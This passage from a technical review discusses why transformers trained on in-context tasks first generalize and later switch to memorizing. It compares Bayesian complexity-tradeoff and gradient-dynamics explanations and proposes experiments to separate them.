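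The network did not need to learn copying before it could develop the hybrid strategy. In one run, the researchers stopped first-layer heads from attending to the previous position, which made copying impossible, and the hybrid strategy still developed at nearly the same pace. In a staircase function, by contrast, learning one term makes the next one easy to find.

### A tradeoff between fit and description length

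Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict such changes of strategy quantitatively. They trained transformers on linear regression, on classification, and on predicting the next ball drawn from an urn with unknown proportions. In each case they compared the network's predictions with those of a memorizing solution, based on the training tasks themselves, and a generalizing one, based only on the distribution those tasks came from.

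They treat the network's output as a weighted average of the two solutions. After $N$ training steps, the logarithm of the memorizing weight divided by the generalizing weight is

$$c\,N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln2\,\bigl(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\bigr).$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the loss advantage of memorizing, and $K$ is the length of the shortest program that carries out a solution. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues approximated it with the compressed file size of each solution's code and stored data. They fitted the constants $c$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the trained networks.

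This formula differs from the transition rule in two ways. First, its complexity term stays fixed during training, while the transition rule's $\lambda\log n$ term grows. Second, the evidence from the data grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$, more slowly than the number of examples, because networks use their data less efficiently than a Bayesian learner would. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the ratio of the complexity term to the loss advantage would mean the switch took four times as many examples.

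The formula's predictions were accurate. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted its constants separately for 72 combinations of setting and network, each with 11 training runs, and held back a fifth of the conditions for testing. In linear regression, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. The time to the switch grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks, as the formula predicts.

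But the formula's three constants are fitted to training behavior, and they can account for much of what the theory itself needs to explain. Wider networks memorized more readily, for instance, and the formula fits this with a smaller $\beta$ rather than calculating how width affects complexity. In three classification conditions, the researchers had to multiply the generalizing solution's code size by five to get a good fit. The formula also doesn't explain how generalization first develops. At $N=0$ it favors the simpler solution, as if an untrained network already generalized, so the researchers applied it only after an initial period of training.

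### Transience without a complexity penalty

A purely dynamical explanation does not require comparing the complexity of the solutions. Training reaches the general solution first because that solution is faster to learn, and then leaves it along a direction in which the loss falls only slowly.

Singh and colleagues built a small model of this kind from vectors that represent parts of the two strategies. It simplifies further if we replace the vectors with numbers and treat the shared parts as already learned. Let $a$ be the part needed only for copying and $d$ the part needed only for the hybrid strategy. The loss is then

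$$L(a,d)=\bigl((1-a)^2+\mu\bigr)(1-d)^2+\alpha a^2d^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the disadvantage of copying and $\alpha$ now measures the competition between the strategies. At $a=1$ and $d=0$, the network copies perfectly and has a loss of $\mu$. Gradient flow leaves $a$ unchanged at first but raises $d$ at the rate $2\mu$. As $d$ grows, the competition term pushes $a$ back toward zero. With $\mu=\alpha=0.1$, the path continues downhill to $a=0$ and $d=1$, where the loss is zero. It needs no noise and crosses no barrier.

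In this model, the loss has a gentle slope at the copying solution, so the solution is not quite a saddle. If $\mu=0$, the slope disappears and copying is permanent. In the full model, copying forms first because its own vector has 20 entries and the hybrid's has 160, and Singh and colleagues note that larger vectors take longer to learn.

The same reasoning applies to ridge regression. With unlimited tasks, ridge regression is the best possible solution, so the loss has no downhill direction from it. Training on a large but finite set of tasks changes the loss only slightly, so the loss should slope gently down from ridge regression and the network should stay nearby for a long time. Both accounts therefore predict that more tasks delay memorization.

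Whether a network generalizes at all may also depend on whether generalization or memorization develops faster. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained networks on sequences from $K$ Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. When $K$ was above a first threshold, the best generalizing solution took the same number of training steps to form regardless of $K$. Below this threshold, memorization developed first.

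Between the first threshold and a second, $K_2^*$, generalization was temporary. Its duration grew roughly as $(K_2^*-K)^{-2}$, so halving the distance to $K_2^*$ made it last about four times as long. Gibson and colleagues attribute the second threshold to the network's limited ability to store and retrieve the chains. Carroll and colleagues also consider limited capacity as one possible explanation for permanent ridge solutions. This explanation is compatible with the Bayesian account, since a network's posterior cannot include a solution that the network cannot represent.

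Transience can occur even without feature learning. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied kernel regression, whose features stay fixed. As the number of training sequences grows, it learns polynomial terms of increasing degree. The terms up to degree three, such as the product of an earlier input, its output and the new input, are enough to approximate ridge regression. The higher-degree terms encode the particular training tasks. Generalization is therefore an early approximation to memorization, and performance on new tasks gets worse once the model learns the higher-degree terms.

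This case connects to both theories because the predictions of kernel regression are also the mean predictions of a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model. The Gaussian process's posterior shifts smoothly as data arrive, without jumping between phases of different $\lambda$. Gradient flow with the same kernel also learns terms with large eigenvalues first. The eigenvalues therefore produce a similar order in training time and in sample size, and the learning coefficient does not affect that order.

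### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Neither longer task lists nor the most successful intervention distinguishes the two explanations. When Singh and colleagues made the matching character in the context identical to the one the network had to label, copying was no longer at a disadvantage, and it persisted. It also persisted in a 12-layer transformer. Both accounts predict this result. On the dynamical account, the downhill slope disappears; on the Bayesian account, copying is presumably simpler and now fits equally well. Other changes should affect training but not the posterior, or the reverse, and so could distinguish the two.

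| Change | Bayesian prediction | Dynamical prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training tasks | later switch | later switch | later switch |
| No loss disadvantage for copying | copying persists | copying persists | copying persists |
| Different learning-rate schedule | same final preference | final solution may change | degree of memorization changed |
| Smaller initial weights | no effect | longer stay if the solution is a saddle | no direct test |
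| Reusing a fixed set of sequences | depends on the number of sequences | can switch with more steps | no direct test |

The learning rate provides the clearest evidence so far for a dynamical effect. Wurgaft and colleagues found that some networks trained at a constant learning rate stopped moving toward the memorizing solution before reaching it, although their formula predicts that they should continue. Gradually lowering the rate brought the networks closer to the formula's predictions. In linear regression, however, this worked when the rate had first risen over 500 steps but failed when it had risen over 5,000. The posterior for a given dataset does not depend on how quickly the learning rate rises.

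The learning rate may also affect which solution a network reaches in grokking. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) examines datasets close to the smallest size that allows generalization. On the same data, small learning rates tended to keep training near the generalizing solution, while large ones led to a memorizing solution that scored better on the paper's own objective.

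Researchers have only partly tested how initialization affects the fade. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, different random initial weights changed the timing of the fade but not its general course. When they disabled the three first-layer heads that had supported copying and retrained from the same initial weights, copying appeared only slightly later, so it was not simply present from the start. Changing the scale of the initial weights would be more informative. Smaller weights should keep the network near a true saddle for longer, but should make little difference on a slope like the one in the simplified model.

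Some experiments have separated the amount of data from the number of tasks. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), networks could still retrieve memorized tasks from a longer list as long as the data per task did not shrink too much. Wider networks could memorize longer lists, but every width had a limit. Both accounts can explain this. In the free-energy account, storing more tasks plausibly raises $\lambda$ and so requires more data in total. In the saddle-to-saddle account, a task that appears less often contributes less to the gradient.

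Turnbull and Simon changed the statistics of the tasks while keeping the number of tasks fixed. Removing the higher-order statistics that distinguish a finite list of tasks from a Gaussian distribution substantially delayed memorization in transformers. A complexity measure based mainly on the list's length would not predict this delay, but a smaller loss advantage for memorizing might explain it.

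The most direct test would be to train a network repeatedly on a fixed dataset smaller than the critical sample size. Carroll and colleagues used new sequences at every step, so the sample size grew with the number of training steps. With a fixed dataset, the posterior would continue to favor the general solution however long training lasted. If the network still left that solution, additional data could not be the reason.
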